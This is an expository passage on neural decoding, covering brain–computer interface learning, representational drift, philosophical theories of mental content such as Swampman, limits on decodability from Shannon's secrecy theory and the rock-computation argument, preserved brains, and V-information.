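At first the monkeys controlled the cursor poorly, but with practice they became accurate from the first minutes of each session. In the 19-day experiment with 15 neurons, performance levelled off after day 8. From then on, 14 of the neurons kept the same preferred direction, which is the direction of movement for which a neuron fires most.

The decoder did not need to be related to arm movements. Ganguly and Carmena shuffled the weights of a decoder for 41 neurons so that it could no longer predict them. Within days the monkey was reaching the target on 94% of trials. The decoder mapped each activity pattern to a fixed output, and the monkey learned to produce patterns that gave the outputs it needed. The experimenters did not choose those patterns.

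The learning was specific to the decoder. When the experimenters swapped in a decoder fitted to arm movements on another day, performance dropped, even though such decoders can predict arm movements equally well. Performance recovered as soon as they restored the old decoder. One monkey practised with both decoders for four days, with different screen colours to distinguish them, and learned to use each almost perfectly. Nine of the 15 neurons had different preferred directions under the two decoders. However, when the experimenters refitted the decoder every day, no stable pattern of tuning emerged.

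Lebedev (2017), in a commentary also titled *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, questions how researchers should measure tuning when the decoder itself constrains it. A neuron with a large weight for rightward movement will tend to fire when the cursor goes right, because its firing pushes the cursor that way. This makes some of the stability less surprising, but probably does not account for all of it, because 15 neurons can produce the same two joint angles in many different combinations, and the monkey kept returning to similar ones.

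Animals learn some decoders faster than others. Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, recorded 85 to 91 neural units in the motor cortex of monkeys. The activity of neurons that share inputs tends to rise and fall together, so most of the shared variation lay in a space of about ten dimensions, which the researchers call the intrinsic manifold.

Suppose two neurons in a monkey's brain always fire together, and their activity drives a cursor. If their summed activity moves the cursor to the right, the monkey can control it. If the experimenter reverses the direction, the monkey can learn to use high activity where it previously used low activity. But if the cursor responds to the difference between the two neurons' activity, it will hardly move until the monkey manages to fire one without the other.

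Sadtler and colleagues tested both kinds of change. Some new decoders assigned different cursor movements to patterns within the manifold, while others required patterns outside it. The monkeys largely regained control with the first kind within hours, but made little progress with the second. Both kinds were equally disruptive at first, and the researchers also matched them for how much individual neurons would have to change their preferred directions. When the researchers restored the original decoder, performance dropped briefly only after practice with the first kind, as expected if the monkeys had learned only that kind.

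Golub, Sadtler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning by neural reassociation*, found that this fast learning pairs a fixed repertoire of activity patterns with new movements. Oby and colleagues (2019), in *New neural activity patterns emerge with long-term learning*, trained monkeys for many days on decoders outside the manifold. The monkeys began to produce new patterns, which were responsible for their improved control. The existing wiring therefore limits which codes an animal can learn in an afternoon, but longer practice can overcome some of those limits.

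### When the activity changes but the behaviour stays the same

When a decoder has many inputs and few outputs, its inputs can change in many ways without changing its output. If it adds two firing rates, for example, 4 and 6 give the same result as 7 and 3. Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024) found that monkeys use this freedom. After learning a new decoder, the monkeys went back to a familiar one and controlled it as well as before, but with neural activity that had become better suited to the new decoder.

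Similar changes occur in many parts of the brain without any obvious learning, a phenomenon called *representational drift*. In an experiment by Driscoll and colleagues (2017), mice ran through a virtual maze that they had already mastered. Neurons in the parietal cortex fired at particular places in the maze, but over days and weeks many of them came to fire at different places, even though the mice continued to run the maze well. A decoder trained on one day's activity did progressively worse on later days, according to the summary in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (2026).

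One possible explanation is that the changes make no difference to whatever reads the activity. *Stability through plasticity* (Natrajan and Fitzgerald, 2025) models drift as random movement among the many sets of synaptic weights that give the same output. In most of these sets, many neurons are either silent or firing at their maximum rate. Small disturbances do not affect such neurons, so drift tends to make a memory more robust, although it also makes the circuit slower to learn. The model shows that drift can be harmless, but it assumes a stable output, so it cannot show that drift in a real brain is restricted to changes that preserve the output. The failure of an experimenter's decoder does not settle the question either, because later neurons may weight the activity differently than the decoder does.

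Another explanation is that the readers adjust, although without a record of the stimulus they cannot directly distinguish a change in the code from a change in the world. *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* (Micou and O'Leary, 2026) shows that the activity can contain enough information to distinguish them. The simulated decoder learned the neurons' tuning on the first day and received no information about the stimulus after that. Each day it tracked which neurons fired together. If a neuron that used to fire with one group started firing with another, while the other neurons kept their old groupings, that neuron had probably changed its tuning.

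Those correlations only show how the neurons are tuned relative to one another. If every neuron's preferred direction rotated 90 degrees clockwise, the correlations would stay the same. The decoder therefore also relies on its estimate from the previous day. It works better when a few neurons change abruptly than when all of them shift slightly, because small shifts look like noise. Micou and O'Leary found such abrupt changes in recordings from the parietal and visual cortex of mice. They do not claim that the brain runs their algorithm, and nobody has yet shown that these changes help real downstream neurons.

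Some proposals need an error signal, and others use only local rules, such as strengthening connections between neurons that fire together. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) suggests using a brain–computer interface to test a related idea, that readers of a neural population need to track its changing structure. The decoder would keep learning, but the experimenter would freeze its estimate of the manifold. If the idea is right, recovery from a disruptive change should be worse, as it was in the paper's simulations.

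Part of the drift may have sources other than the synapses and the readers. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* attributes some drift to changes in how animals sample a stimulus. A mouse that looks at a different part of the same picture receives a different input, so a change in its visual cortex activity doesn't necessarily mean that the code has changed. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (2025) proposes that drift can happen even if the synapses stay the same. These explanations are compatible, and how much each contributes may differ between brain areas.

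### Content from selection and learning

In the signalling game, signal A can end up standing for state 1 or state 2, though its physical form is the same in both cases. What it stands for depends on how the receiver responds to it and on the past wins that produced that response. Several philosophers have built theories of meaning on this kind of history.

Ruth Millikan argues in *Biosemantics* (1989) that what a state represents depends on the system that uses it. That system's response to the state evolved or developed because it had useful effects, and the state represents the condition the world had to be in for those effects to occur. For example, when a small dark object passes in front of a frog, neurons fire and the tongue shoots out. This response survived because the object was often food, so according to Millikan the neural activity represents food. If someone throws a small pellet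 and the frog snaps at it, the activity misrepresents the pellet as food.

A purely statistical account has trouble explaining this mistake. The neurons fire for both flies and pellets, so their activity carries information about small dark moving things, and neither response counts as an error. Millikan's theory supplies a standard of correctness, but philosophers who share her general approach disagree about how to apply it. Karen Neander argues in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017) that the frog represents something small, dark and moving, because its visual system has the function of responding to such things. On her view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no perceptual mistake.

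Evolution is too slow to explain the monkeys' success with a shuffled decoder. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Nicholas Shea (2018) allows learning from feedback and contributions to an organism's survival to play the same role as natural selection. He asks which outcomes these processes have stabilized, and then which correlations inside the system explain how it achieves them. On this account, a pattern of activity that had no particular connection with moving the cursor right could come to represent that movement once rewards had shaped how the monkey used the pattern. Whatever reads the pattern needs only a response shaped by past results, so the account avoids Bickhard's regress of interpreters.

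Drift seems to threaten any theory that bases content on history, because today's pattern may never have occurred before. Millikan's example of the honeybee dance suggests a reply. The angle of a bee's dance indicates the direction of food. Even a dance at an angle that no bee in the hive has used before has content, because selection favoured a general rule that links angles to directions. A drifting population could similarly keep its content if its readers follow a rule that tracks the changes. It is less clear whether the population keeps its content if the readers just happen to go on working.

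### Swampman

In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and appears to write philosophy. Davidson thought that Swampman could not recognize the friends, because he had never met them, and that his words would mean nothing. Davidson was concerned with the causal history of thoughts and did not hold Millikan's theory, but the case has become a standard objection to theories like hers, in which content depends on selection or learning. Swampman has no evolutionary ancestors and has learned nothing, so these theories imply that none of his brain states represents anything, although they work exactly as Davidson's did.

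Millikan accepts this result. She says her theory describes what representations are in the actual world, much as chemistry describes what water is. A liquid that only looked and tasted like water would not refute the claim that water is H₂O, and likewise an imaginary man does not refute a theory of real brains. This comparison fairly answers anyone who rejects the theory just because what it implies about Swampman sounds odd. It is less convincing against the objection that the theory misses the role of content in explaining behavior. Swampman would avoid a car for the same immediate reasons as Davidson, and it seems natural to say that he avoids it because he sees it.

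In Shea's theory, Swampman has no representations in his first instant, but he begins to accumulate a history as soon as he acts. Successful behaviour and feedback can soon give him representations. He lacks them at first because, in Shea's view, talk of representation helps to explain how a system achieves outcomes that some process has stabilized, and no such process has yet taken place.

A theory of function can also drop the requirement of a history. In *Functions* (1987), John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter define a biological function by an organ's tendency to help its owner survive in its natural habitat. Under a theory of content built on such functions, Swampman could have representations immediately. But the theory would then need to specify the natural habitat of a creature made by lightning. Malfunction also becomes harder to explain, because a badly damaged heart may have no tendency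 to pump blood even though pumping blood is still its function.

A smaller version of the problem arises in the signalling game. Suppose someone accidentally fills the urns with the balls that a successful game would have left after a million rounds. The players will win almost every time from the start, and the signal will carry nearly a full bit about the state. Likewise, a decoder trained on recordings of Davidson's brain would work just as well on Swampman's. If their brain states represent different things, recordings of their activity could not reveal the difference.

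## What is decodable in principle

A decoder uses only a brain's present state, not its history. Information about a feature is *decodable in principle* if a decoder without practical limits could recover it from that state. Such a decoder would measure every molecule, have exact figures for how often each physical state occurs with each value of the feature, and have unlimited time to calculate.

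Let x be the physical state of a system and s the feature, with a probability assigned to every situation that could arise. The feature is fully decodable in principle if H(s|x) = 0, which means that every possible state occurs with only one value of s. It is partly decodable if I(s;x) > 0. Whether a feature is decodable depends on which situations are included, as with the earlier neuron whose spike count indicated tilt only if every line was bright.

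### Why decoding fails

Real decoders fail for three different reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Reason | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The information is absent | Two different lights that affect the eye identically | Nothing, unless another source has the information |
| It is present but unmeasured | Neurons whose responses cancel out within a voxel | A better instrument |
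| It is measured but out of reach | An encrypted message | More data, a better method or more computing power |

A mixture of red and green light can look exactly like pure yellow light, because each of the eye's three types of colour receptor responds equally to both. The difference between the lights never enters the visual system, so no analysis of the brain could reveal it.

In the voxel example, one group of neurons fires for upright lines and another fires just as strongly for tilted ones. If both groups lie in the same voxel, the blood signal may be the same for both kinds of line. An electrode next to one of the groups would pick up the difference.

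Measured information can be out of reach because there are too few examples to learn from. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, presents a theorem by Leslie Valiant about how many examples are enough. Suppose a researcher has N candidate decoders, one of which is always right. The researcher picks any candidate that fits all the training trials. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new trials of the same kind will be at most ε, provided the number of training trials is at least

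m = (1/ε) × ln(N/δ)

For a million candidates, an error rate of 10% and 99% confidence, the formula gives about 184 trials. Twenty neurons that can each be silent or firing have 1,048,576 patterns. If the candidates include every way of labelling those patterns "cat" or "dog", the formula gives about 7.3 million trials. With 500 neurons, no experiment could be long enough. Researchers therefore have to restrict the candidates, for example to linear decoders, and risk excluding the one that works.

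### An encrypted message

Information can also be out of reach because extracting it takes too much computation, and encryption is the clearest example. Shannon (1949), in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, asked how much encrypted text an eavesdropper needs before only one message fits it.

One of his examples is a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another letter throughout the message. The key is the list of replacements, and there are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys. Most keys turn a given piece of encrypted text into gibberish, because English is highly predictable. A letter chosen at random would carry about 4.7 bits, but a letter of English text carries only about 1.5, which leaves 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter. The length at which a single solution usually remains is roughly

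key entropy / redundancy per letter = 88.4 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters

Shannon's own rounder figures give about 30. With 15 letters, many messages are still plausible, and with 50 there is usually only one.

Modern ciphers can use a key of 128 bits. By the same formula, about 40 letters of encrypted English are enough to single out the message, so a whole intercepted page contains all the information needed to read it and is decodable in principle. In practice nobody can decode it, because a machine that tested a billion billion keys every second would need about five trillion years, on average, to find the right one.

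A small key does not guarantee this difficulty. Shannon calculated that trying the keys of the letter-replacement cipher at a million per second would also take trillions of years, yet people solve such ciphers as newspaper puzzles. They guess what one common letter stands for, check whether the result looks like English, and go on to the next letter. If every test could rule out half of the remaining keys, 88 tests would be enough. Shannon therefore advised cipher designers to make each small piece of the message depend on a large part of the key, so that a partly correct guess gives no sign of progress.

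Nobody has proved that modern ciphers have no such shortcut. The US standards agency NIST writes of its own standard, AES, that "no one can be sure" how long it will remain secure. So "out of reach" always means out of reach of known methods.

If the sender instead uses a random key as long as the message, and uses it only once, every message of that length remains possible, so the encrypted text contains no information about the message's content and unlimited computing power would not help. The two kinds of encrypted text can look equally random, so a failed attempt to read one does not show whether the information is absent or just too hard to extract. The same is true when a neuroscientist's decoder fails.

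Examples are not always enough to learn a rule. Aaronson describes rules whose outputs no efficient procedure can distinguish from random ones without a secret key. A learner could see a huge number of inputs with their correct outputs and still fail to predict the next output, even though the rule is short and easy to apply with the key. This depends on standard but unproven assumptions in cryptography. There is no obvious reason for brains to encode information this way, since their own neurons have to respond to it quickly. But activity that is easy to decode for neurons with the right connections could still be hard for an outsider to decode.

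### Later stages cannot add information

Information often passes through several stages on its way to a reader. Suppose that s affects r₁, and that r₂ depends on s only through r₁. The *data processing inequality* then gives

I(s;r₂) ≤ I(s;r₁)

Anyone who has r₁ could carry out the second stage themselves, adding random noise if necessary, and so learn anything they could have learned from r₂.

For example, the 80/20 neuron from earlier carries 0.28 bits about which of two stimuli appeared. Suppose a second neuron copies it correctly 90% of the time. The second neuron then fires on 74% of A trials and 26% of B trials, and carries about 0.17 bits. A third neuron that receives input only from the second can carry at most 0.17 bits, however it responds to that input.

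Light from a face affects the visual cortex only through the retinas. Their combined output therefore carries at least as much information about the face as any later area gets from the eyes. The comparison must include the retinas' recent output, because activity in the cortex can outlast the signal that caused it. Later areas may also have information from other sources. Someone who recognizes a voice, or remembers who walked into the room a minute ago, may be able to identify a blurred face when the retinal signal alone is not enough.

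We therefore learn little from the claim that "area A contains information about faces" by itself, because the optic nerve also contains that information, as does the light before it reaches the eye. The finding does show that the information was not lost on the way to A, but this would be unsurprising in most visual areas. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, add that a linear decoder has a good chance of finding any difference between two experimental conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

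A decoder may still work better on a later area than on the retina. This doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because a decoder's score is only a lower bound on the information present, and a later area may put what it receives into a form that a simple decoder can use more easily.

### Rocks, walls and arbitrary mappings

So far, the rule that connects physical states to feature values has been allowed to take any form. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, with this much freedom, almost any object performs almost any computation. Their argument also applies to encoding:

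1. An object encodes a sequence of values if some mapping takes its successive physical states to those values.
2. Any mapping counts, however complicated or arbitrary.
3. An ordinary object, such as a rock, is never in exactly the same total physical state twice.
4. For any sequence of values, there is therefore a mapping that assigns the values to the rock's successive states.
5. The rock therefore encodes every sequence, and it is trivial to say that a brain encodes one.

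Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's version in detail. Putnam considers a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. He defines A as all the physical states the rock passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and B as those from the other three minutes. Under these definitions, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the machine would. Putnam supports the third premise by pointing out that radiation and gravity from outside constantly affect the rock, so its exact state keeps changing.

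Searle claims that the wall behind him runs WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. Shagrir notes in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* that such claims imply that a human and a rock have the same functional organization. If the claims are true, the brain's functional organization cannot explain the mind.

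The argument is valid, so a reply has to reject a premise, and the second is the obvious one to reject. Putnam's mapping resembles an overfitted decoder. It fits all seven minutes because he assigned the labels after the rock had gone through its states, and it predicts nothing about the eighth. Philosophers have proposed several restrictions that would exclude such a mapping.

Chalmers requires the mapping to hold in cases that did not occur. If a machine alternates between A and B, it must go to B whenever it is in A, however it got there. Putnam's rock fails this test because a slightly warmer breeze at 12:03 would have put it in a state that the mapping doesn't cover. A real program also has many states that it doesn't enter on a given run, and the object must have counterparts for those too.

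Chalmers himself found a way around this requirement. Suppose the rock contains a natural clock, which reliably goes through a fixed series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial setting can stand for a different starting point, and the clock's states for the steps that follow. Such a rock meets the requirement for every program that takes no input. Chalmers responds that programs without input have too little structure to describe a mind, since each state leads to only one other. He also requires that the object respond correctly to every possible input, and that separate parts of the program's state correspond to separate regions of the object.

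These conditions exclude ordinary rocks and walls, but an object could still meet them if each of its parts kept a full record of every part's past states. Such an object with three parts would triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger. Chalmers thinks these objects do not really perform the computation, and he accepts that his definition needs a further condition to exclude them.

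A different objection is that events that never happened should not matter. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that any open physical system goes through the same series of states as a program does on one particular run. Chalmers discusses a related case from the philosopher Tim Maudlin. Blocking a connection that a system was not using at the time would stop the system from responding correctly to some inputs it never received, but it seems odd that this should change its conscious experience.

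This may be a serious problem for theories that identify consciousness with computation. It is much less of a problem for information, which depends on how what happened relates to what could have happened. Shannon likewise said that the keys a cipher's sender might have chosen matter as much as the actual one, because without them there would be no secrecy. Searle's wall carries no information about what he is typing if its molecules would have moved the same way whatever he typed.

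Another possible restriction is that someone must fix the mapping in advance. Petroncini, in a LessWrong post, points out that engineers know which voltages in a computer chip count as 0 and 1 before anyone runs a program. No one can write down Putnam's mapping until they know what the program did.

Researchers can work out a mapping after the code has formed, as long as the mapping does not depend on the answers it will later be used to find. Scholars learned to read Egyptian hieroglyphs long after the scribes had died, and the texts had their content all along. Neural decoders are also built after the brain has formed its code, and experimenters freeze a decoder before testing it on held-out trials so that the answers for those trials cannot influence it.

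Requiring the mapping to be fixed in advance can also exclude too little. If a recorded speech plays every day at noon, someone can make a table before the first broadcast that pairs each second after noon with the word spoken at that second. Anyone with the table and a clock can then "decode" the speech correctly every day, even though the clock supplies only the time and all the words come from the table.

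A mapping must therefore not perform the computation it attributes to the system. Aaronson considers how someone could use a waterfall to play chess. They would have to translate a chess position into a starting state of the water, let it fall, and translate the final state into a good move. He conjectures that any program that plays chess with the help of a waterfall could play equally well without it, using similar amounts of time and memory. If he is right, the translation computes the moves.

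Computer scientists face the same issue when they compare the difficulty of two problems. To show that solving one problem would help solve another, they need a way to translate between them. If the translator could solve the second problem on its own, the comparison is meaningless. Aaronson concludes that calling two computations equivalent is meaningful only if a translator too weak to solve either problem can convert between them.

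Aaronson's argument has two weak points. It rests on an unproved conjecture about waterfalls, and it assumes a "reasonable" way of describing the water's states. Someone could choose a description that already contains the best chess move. Aaronson answers that every computational problem presupposes some format for its input, and that a description with the chess moves built in would no longer describe just a waterfall. This reply is sensible, but whoever sets the problem must still judge what counts as "reasonable".

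A limit on the translator's power would also be too strict for decoding. Encrypted text contains its message, even though breaking the cipher takes an enormous amount of work. A better test is whether the translator could produce the same result without the object. Nobody could recover the message without the encrypted text, however much they calculated, but the program would play chess just as well without the waterfall.

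With these restrictions, we can say why a brain encodes things that a rock does not. A single fixed mapping from the object's state must give the right answer across many situations, including new ones, and it must do worse when that state is missing or swapped for another. These conditions concern only information, so a tree's rings can still meet them. Trained neural networks raise a similar problem, because a flexible enough mapping can find almost any pattern in their activations.

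### A preserved brain

Decoding a preserved, inactive brain is hard because none of the usual ways of testing a decoder work on it. The brain does not respond to pictures, and its owner cannot report memories. *Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation* fixes brain tissue with chemicals and then stores it at a very low temperature. This preserves the connections between neurons and probably the positions of most large molecules, but it stops all activity and destroys the electrical and chemical differences across cell membranes.

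Suppose a mouse has learned a route through a maze and its brain is no longer active. The route is decodable in principle if one rule would give the right route for every brain that different training could have produced. Such a rule can exist only if the brain's structure differs according to what the mouse learned. If the memory depended on ongoing activity, the information was lost when the activity stopped.

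Several findings suggest that long-term memories do not need continuous brain activity. The review *Structural brain preservation* describes operations in which surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, with no major effect on long-term memory. In one experiment, roundworms also kept a learned behaviour after being frozen and revived. However, *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* notes that nobody has independently replicated this experiment, and that a roundworm has only about 300 neurons, compared with roughly 86 billion in a human brain.

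In all these cases, the same living nervous system starts working again. This suggests that something surviving the pause carries the memory, but it does not show that chemical fixation preserves the same thing, or that an outside observer could read it. It is also unclear where the memory is stored. Dendritic spines, the small projections on which many synapses sit, can disappear from neurons in the cold and return to the same places on rewarming, so the spines cannot be the only record of their positions.

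Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists about these questions between August and October 2024 for *What are memories made of?*. Thirty-three had published on the physical basis of memory, and the other 279 came from the abstract lists of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. The survey asked them to assume that the preservation had worked perfectly. About three-quarters finished it.

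| Question, in shortened form | Answers |
|---|---|
| Do long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular details? | 70.5% agreed |
| Could someone in theory read at least one specific memory from a static snapshot of a whole brain, including its molecules? | 45.6% agreed, 32.1% disagreed |
| Would a preserved brain retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories? | Median probability 41% |
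| Could a preserved brain and recordings from other animals of the species yield a digital copy that behaves as if it had the original's memories? | Median probability 40% |
| Could it do so with recordings from the same animal as well? | Median probability 62% |

The median answer was 41%, but the answers clustered around two values, about 10% and about 75%. The median was 30% among the memory specialists and 50% in the conference group, but there were so few specialists that this difference could easily be chance. Respondents' own estimates also correlated strongly with their guesses about their colleagues' answers, which suggests that many did not realize how divided the field was.

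The first two rows of the table are hard to reconcile. If a memory consists of lasting changes in structure, then a snapshot that includes every molecule should contain it. Some respondents may have thought that "mainly" left room for something else, and others may have been thinking about whether anyone could read the snapshot. Asked what else a reader would need, 46.5% chose recordings of changing neural activity and 43.0% chose facts about the animal's experiences and mental states. Those facts would be useful as labels for building a decoder, so someone could want them while believing that the memory was fully present. A low probability can therefore mean that the information is absent or that it is present but could not be read.

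A survey like this can show whether experts agree. A 2016 review claimed a "clear consensus" that memories are stored in specific groups of synapses. The 70.5% figure broadly supports this, but respondents did not agree on which physical details someone would have to measure to read them. The evidence about expert opinion is also limited, because only 12.1% of the specialists and 7.3% of the conference group responded. One listed affiliation is the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in preservation, although the invitation did not reveal the specific questions.

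The 41% summarizes how confident the respondents are, and several described their own answers as guesses. Even complete agreement among them would not show that the information is in the preserved brains. Researchers could get better evidence by teaching two groups of mice different routes through the same maze, preserving all the brains, and building a decoder from some of them with the routes labelled. If the decoder then identified the routes of the remaining mice well above chance, the preserved structure would have to carry some information about what they had learned. If it failed, the memory might be missing from the tissue, too fine for the microscope to resolve, or stored so differently in each mouse that a few hundred brains were not enough to find the rule.

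## What a limited reader can extract

A telephone directory lists people alphabetically by name. Anyone can find a person's number within seconds, but finding the owner of a number may require reading the whole book. The directory contains the information needed for both searches, and a decoder without practical limits could do either. How much a reader with limited time or abilities can extract also depends on how the information is arranged.

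In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh distinguished a structural view of explicitness, based on the form in which a system stores information, from a process view, based on how easily the system can access it. He proposed measuring explicitness by how much computation a given creature must do to extract the information. The numeral "5" and the phrase "the fifth root of 3125" pick out the same number, but most people have to do some work to get the number from the phrase, unless they have memorized the powers of five. Explicitness on this account depends on the reader and comes in degrees. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) also treats it as a matter of degree, but keeps a structural requirement.

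Neuroscientists usually think of the reader as a downstream neuron. Kriegeskorte and Douglas call information "explicit" if downstream neurons can read it out directly, and they take success with a linear decoder as a sign of this. A linear decoder computes a weighted sum of the activity, and a neuron that receives enough of the activity pattern could compute a similar sum through its synapses. Information that is present but takes more steps to extract is implicit for such a reader.

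### An edge between two patches

Suppose neuron 1 fires when the left half of a small patch of a picture is bright, and neuron 2 fires when the right half is bright. Each half is bright on 50% of trials, independently of the other. The feature is whether there is an edge between the halves, meaning that one is bright and the other dark. This relation is called XOR, short for "exclusive or". The fourth column of the table shows neuron 3, which comes up later.

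| Neuron 1 (r₁) | Neuron 2 (r₂) | Edge? | Neuron 3 (r₃ = r₁ × r₂) | r₁ + r₂ − 2r₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | No | 1 | 0 |

Neuron 1 alone carries no information about the edge. If it fires, the left half is bright, but the right half is still equally likely to be bright or dark, so the probability of an edge stays at 50%. The same goes for neuron 2. Together, the two neurons determine whether there is an edge, so they carry the full 1 bit.

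A common kind of linear decoder, the logistic readout, calculates a score and turns it into a probability that there is an edge:

score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + b

p(edge) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of zero corresponds to a probability of 50%. Such a reader is usually graded by its log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the correct answer. The loss is 0 when that probability is 100% and 1 bit when it is 50%, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

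The two patterns with an edge get scores of w₁ + b and w₂ + b, and the two without one get b and w₁ + w₂ + b. Both pairs add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, so they have the same average score whatever the weights are. Since log loss penalizes confident mistakes more than it rewards confident successes, the best logistic readout gives an edge a probability of 50% every time. Its average loss is 1 bit, the same as without the neurons, so it extracts zero bits.

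A hard threshold that gives the answer "edge" whenever r₁ + r₂ exceeds 0.5 looks better, because it is right about three of the four patterns and wrong only when both halves are bright. This 75% accuracy is compatible with zero bits because the logistic readout must also assign a probability to each answer. With the score 2(r₁ + r₂) − 1, the readout has the same decision boundary as the threshold, and it gives the correct answer a probability of 73% on three patterns but only 5% on the fourth. Its average loss is 1.44 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit from always assigning 50%.

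If we add neuron 3, which fires only when neurons 1 and 2 both fire, its response r₃ is the product of theirs. The weighted sum r₁ + r₂ − 2r₃ is then exactly 1 when there is an edge and 0 when there is not. A logistic readout with the score 10(r₁ + r₂ − 2r₃) − 5 assigns the correct answer a probability of 99.3% in every case, with a loss of about 0.01 bits, and larger weights bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

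On a graph with one axis for each of the first two neurons, the four patterns are the corners of a square. The edge patterns are at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the other two. Adding neuron 3 as a third axis raises one corner above the others, and a flat plane can then separate the two kinds of pattern. This works because neuron 3 multiplies its inputs. If it averaged them, a linear reader could get the same information by changing its weights on the first two neurons.

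### Information for a stated class of readers

The amount of Shannon information did not change when neuron 3 joined in, since anyone who knows r₁ and r₂ already knows r₃. A measure that does register the difference appears in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020). It starts with a class of permitted readers, V, each of which gives a probability for every value of the feature. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average loss that readers in the class can achieve or approach:

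H_V(s|r) = lowest average of −log₂ f[r](s), over all readers f in V

Here f[r](s) is the probability that reader f gives to the true value s after receiving the activity r. H_V(s) is the lowest average loss without any activity. The V-information is the difference:

I_V(r→s) = H_V(s) − H_V(s|r)

If V contains only logistic readouts, neurons 1 and 2 together have zero bits of V-information about the edge, and all three neurons have 1 bit. Both amounts are 1 bit if V contains every possible function, because V-information then equals Shannon's mutual information. V-information cannot be negative, because Xu and colleagues require every V to include readouts that ignore the activity.

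Computation can therefore increase V-information. This does not conflict with the data processing inequality, which assumes a reader that could carry out any later stage unaided. A logistic readout cannot multiply r₁ by r₂, so it can extract more when neuron 3 does the multiplication. If V already included readers that multiply, neuron 3 would add nothing. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message, which adds no Shannon information but makes it much easier for a language-processing program to predict something from the text. In the edge example, V-information can never exceed the 1 bit present from the start, because the readers can match the overall frequency of edges.

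V-information, unlike mutual information, can change when the two variables are swapped. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but no known method can quickly recover very large primes from their product. For a reader with realistic computing limits, the primes therefore have a lot of V-information about the product, but the product has very little about the primes. This asymmetry does not explain why we say that a neuron encodes a stimulus and not the reverse, because either one may be easier to predict from the other.

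V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, because a restricted class of readers has less room to overfit. For linear readers with bounded weights and inputs, Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimation error that halves each time the number of trials quadruples. For a linear reader that predicts a continuous feature with a fixed margin of uncertainty, V-information amounts to the variance that an ordinary regression explains, so many neuroscientists have been measuring a form of V-information for years.

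### Charging for the decoder

V-information is computed using only decoders from a chosen class, with no penalty for their complexity. Minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, allows any decoder but adds a penalty that grows with the decoder's complexity.

Suppose two people have the same recordings from 100 trials, but only one of them, the sender, knows which trials had an edge. If a trial is equally likely to have an edge or not, sending the answers one by one takes 100 bits. Alternatively, the sender can describe a decoder and then send corrections for the trials it gets wrong. For neurons 1 and 2, a table with an answer for each of the four patterns needs no corrections, so the sender sends only 4 bits instead of 100, plus a few to say that a table follows.

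Tables grow quickly with the number of neurons. With 20 neurons, a table needs more than a million answers, even to replace only 100. A linear decoder with 20 weights and a threshold, each written with 8 bits, takes 168 bits to describe. That is still too many to save space on 100 answers, but the decoder can save a lot on 1,000 if it predicts them well. A decoder that has only memorized randomly assigned labels saves no space on average, because its description has to contain whatever it memorized.

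The choice of 8 bits per weight is arbitrary, and another version of the method avoids it. The sender and receiver agree on how to train a decoder and retrain it after each batch of answers. Sending each new answer then takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the current decoder gave that answer. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov used this version in 2020 to study what language models encode.

Suppose that, over 100 trials, decoders for two brain areas both become 90% accurate and 90% confident. The decoder for area A reaches this level after 20 trials and the decoder for area B after 80, and each guesses until then. Encoding the 100 answers takes about 58 bits with recordings from area A and 89 with recordings from area B. The information in area A is easier to learn to extract, even though the final accuracies are the same.

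### Untangling objects

Recognizing a face in varying light and from different angles is a much larger problem of the same kind as the edge example, which needed one extra neuron. *Untangling invariant object recognition* (DiCarlo and Cox, 2007) starts with the roughly one million cells whose fibres leave the retina. Their response to each glimpse of a face is a point in a space with one dimension for each cell. As the face turns, moves or comes closer, the point travels over a curved surface, which DiCarlo and Cox call the object's manifold.

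Another face has its own manifold, and in the retina the two are tangled like two sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. The manifolds don't intersect, so the activity still determines which face is present, but no flat boundary can separate them. DiCarlo and Cox conclude that recognition is usually hard because the information is badly formatted, not because it is missing. They allow for exceptions, such as an object so heavily hidden that it produces the same image as a different one.

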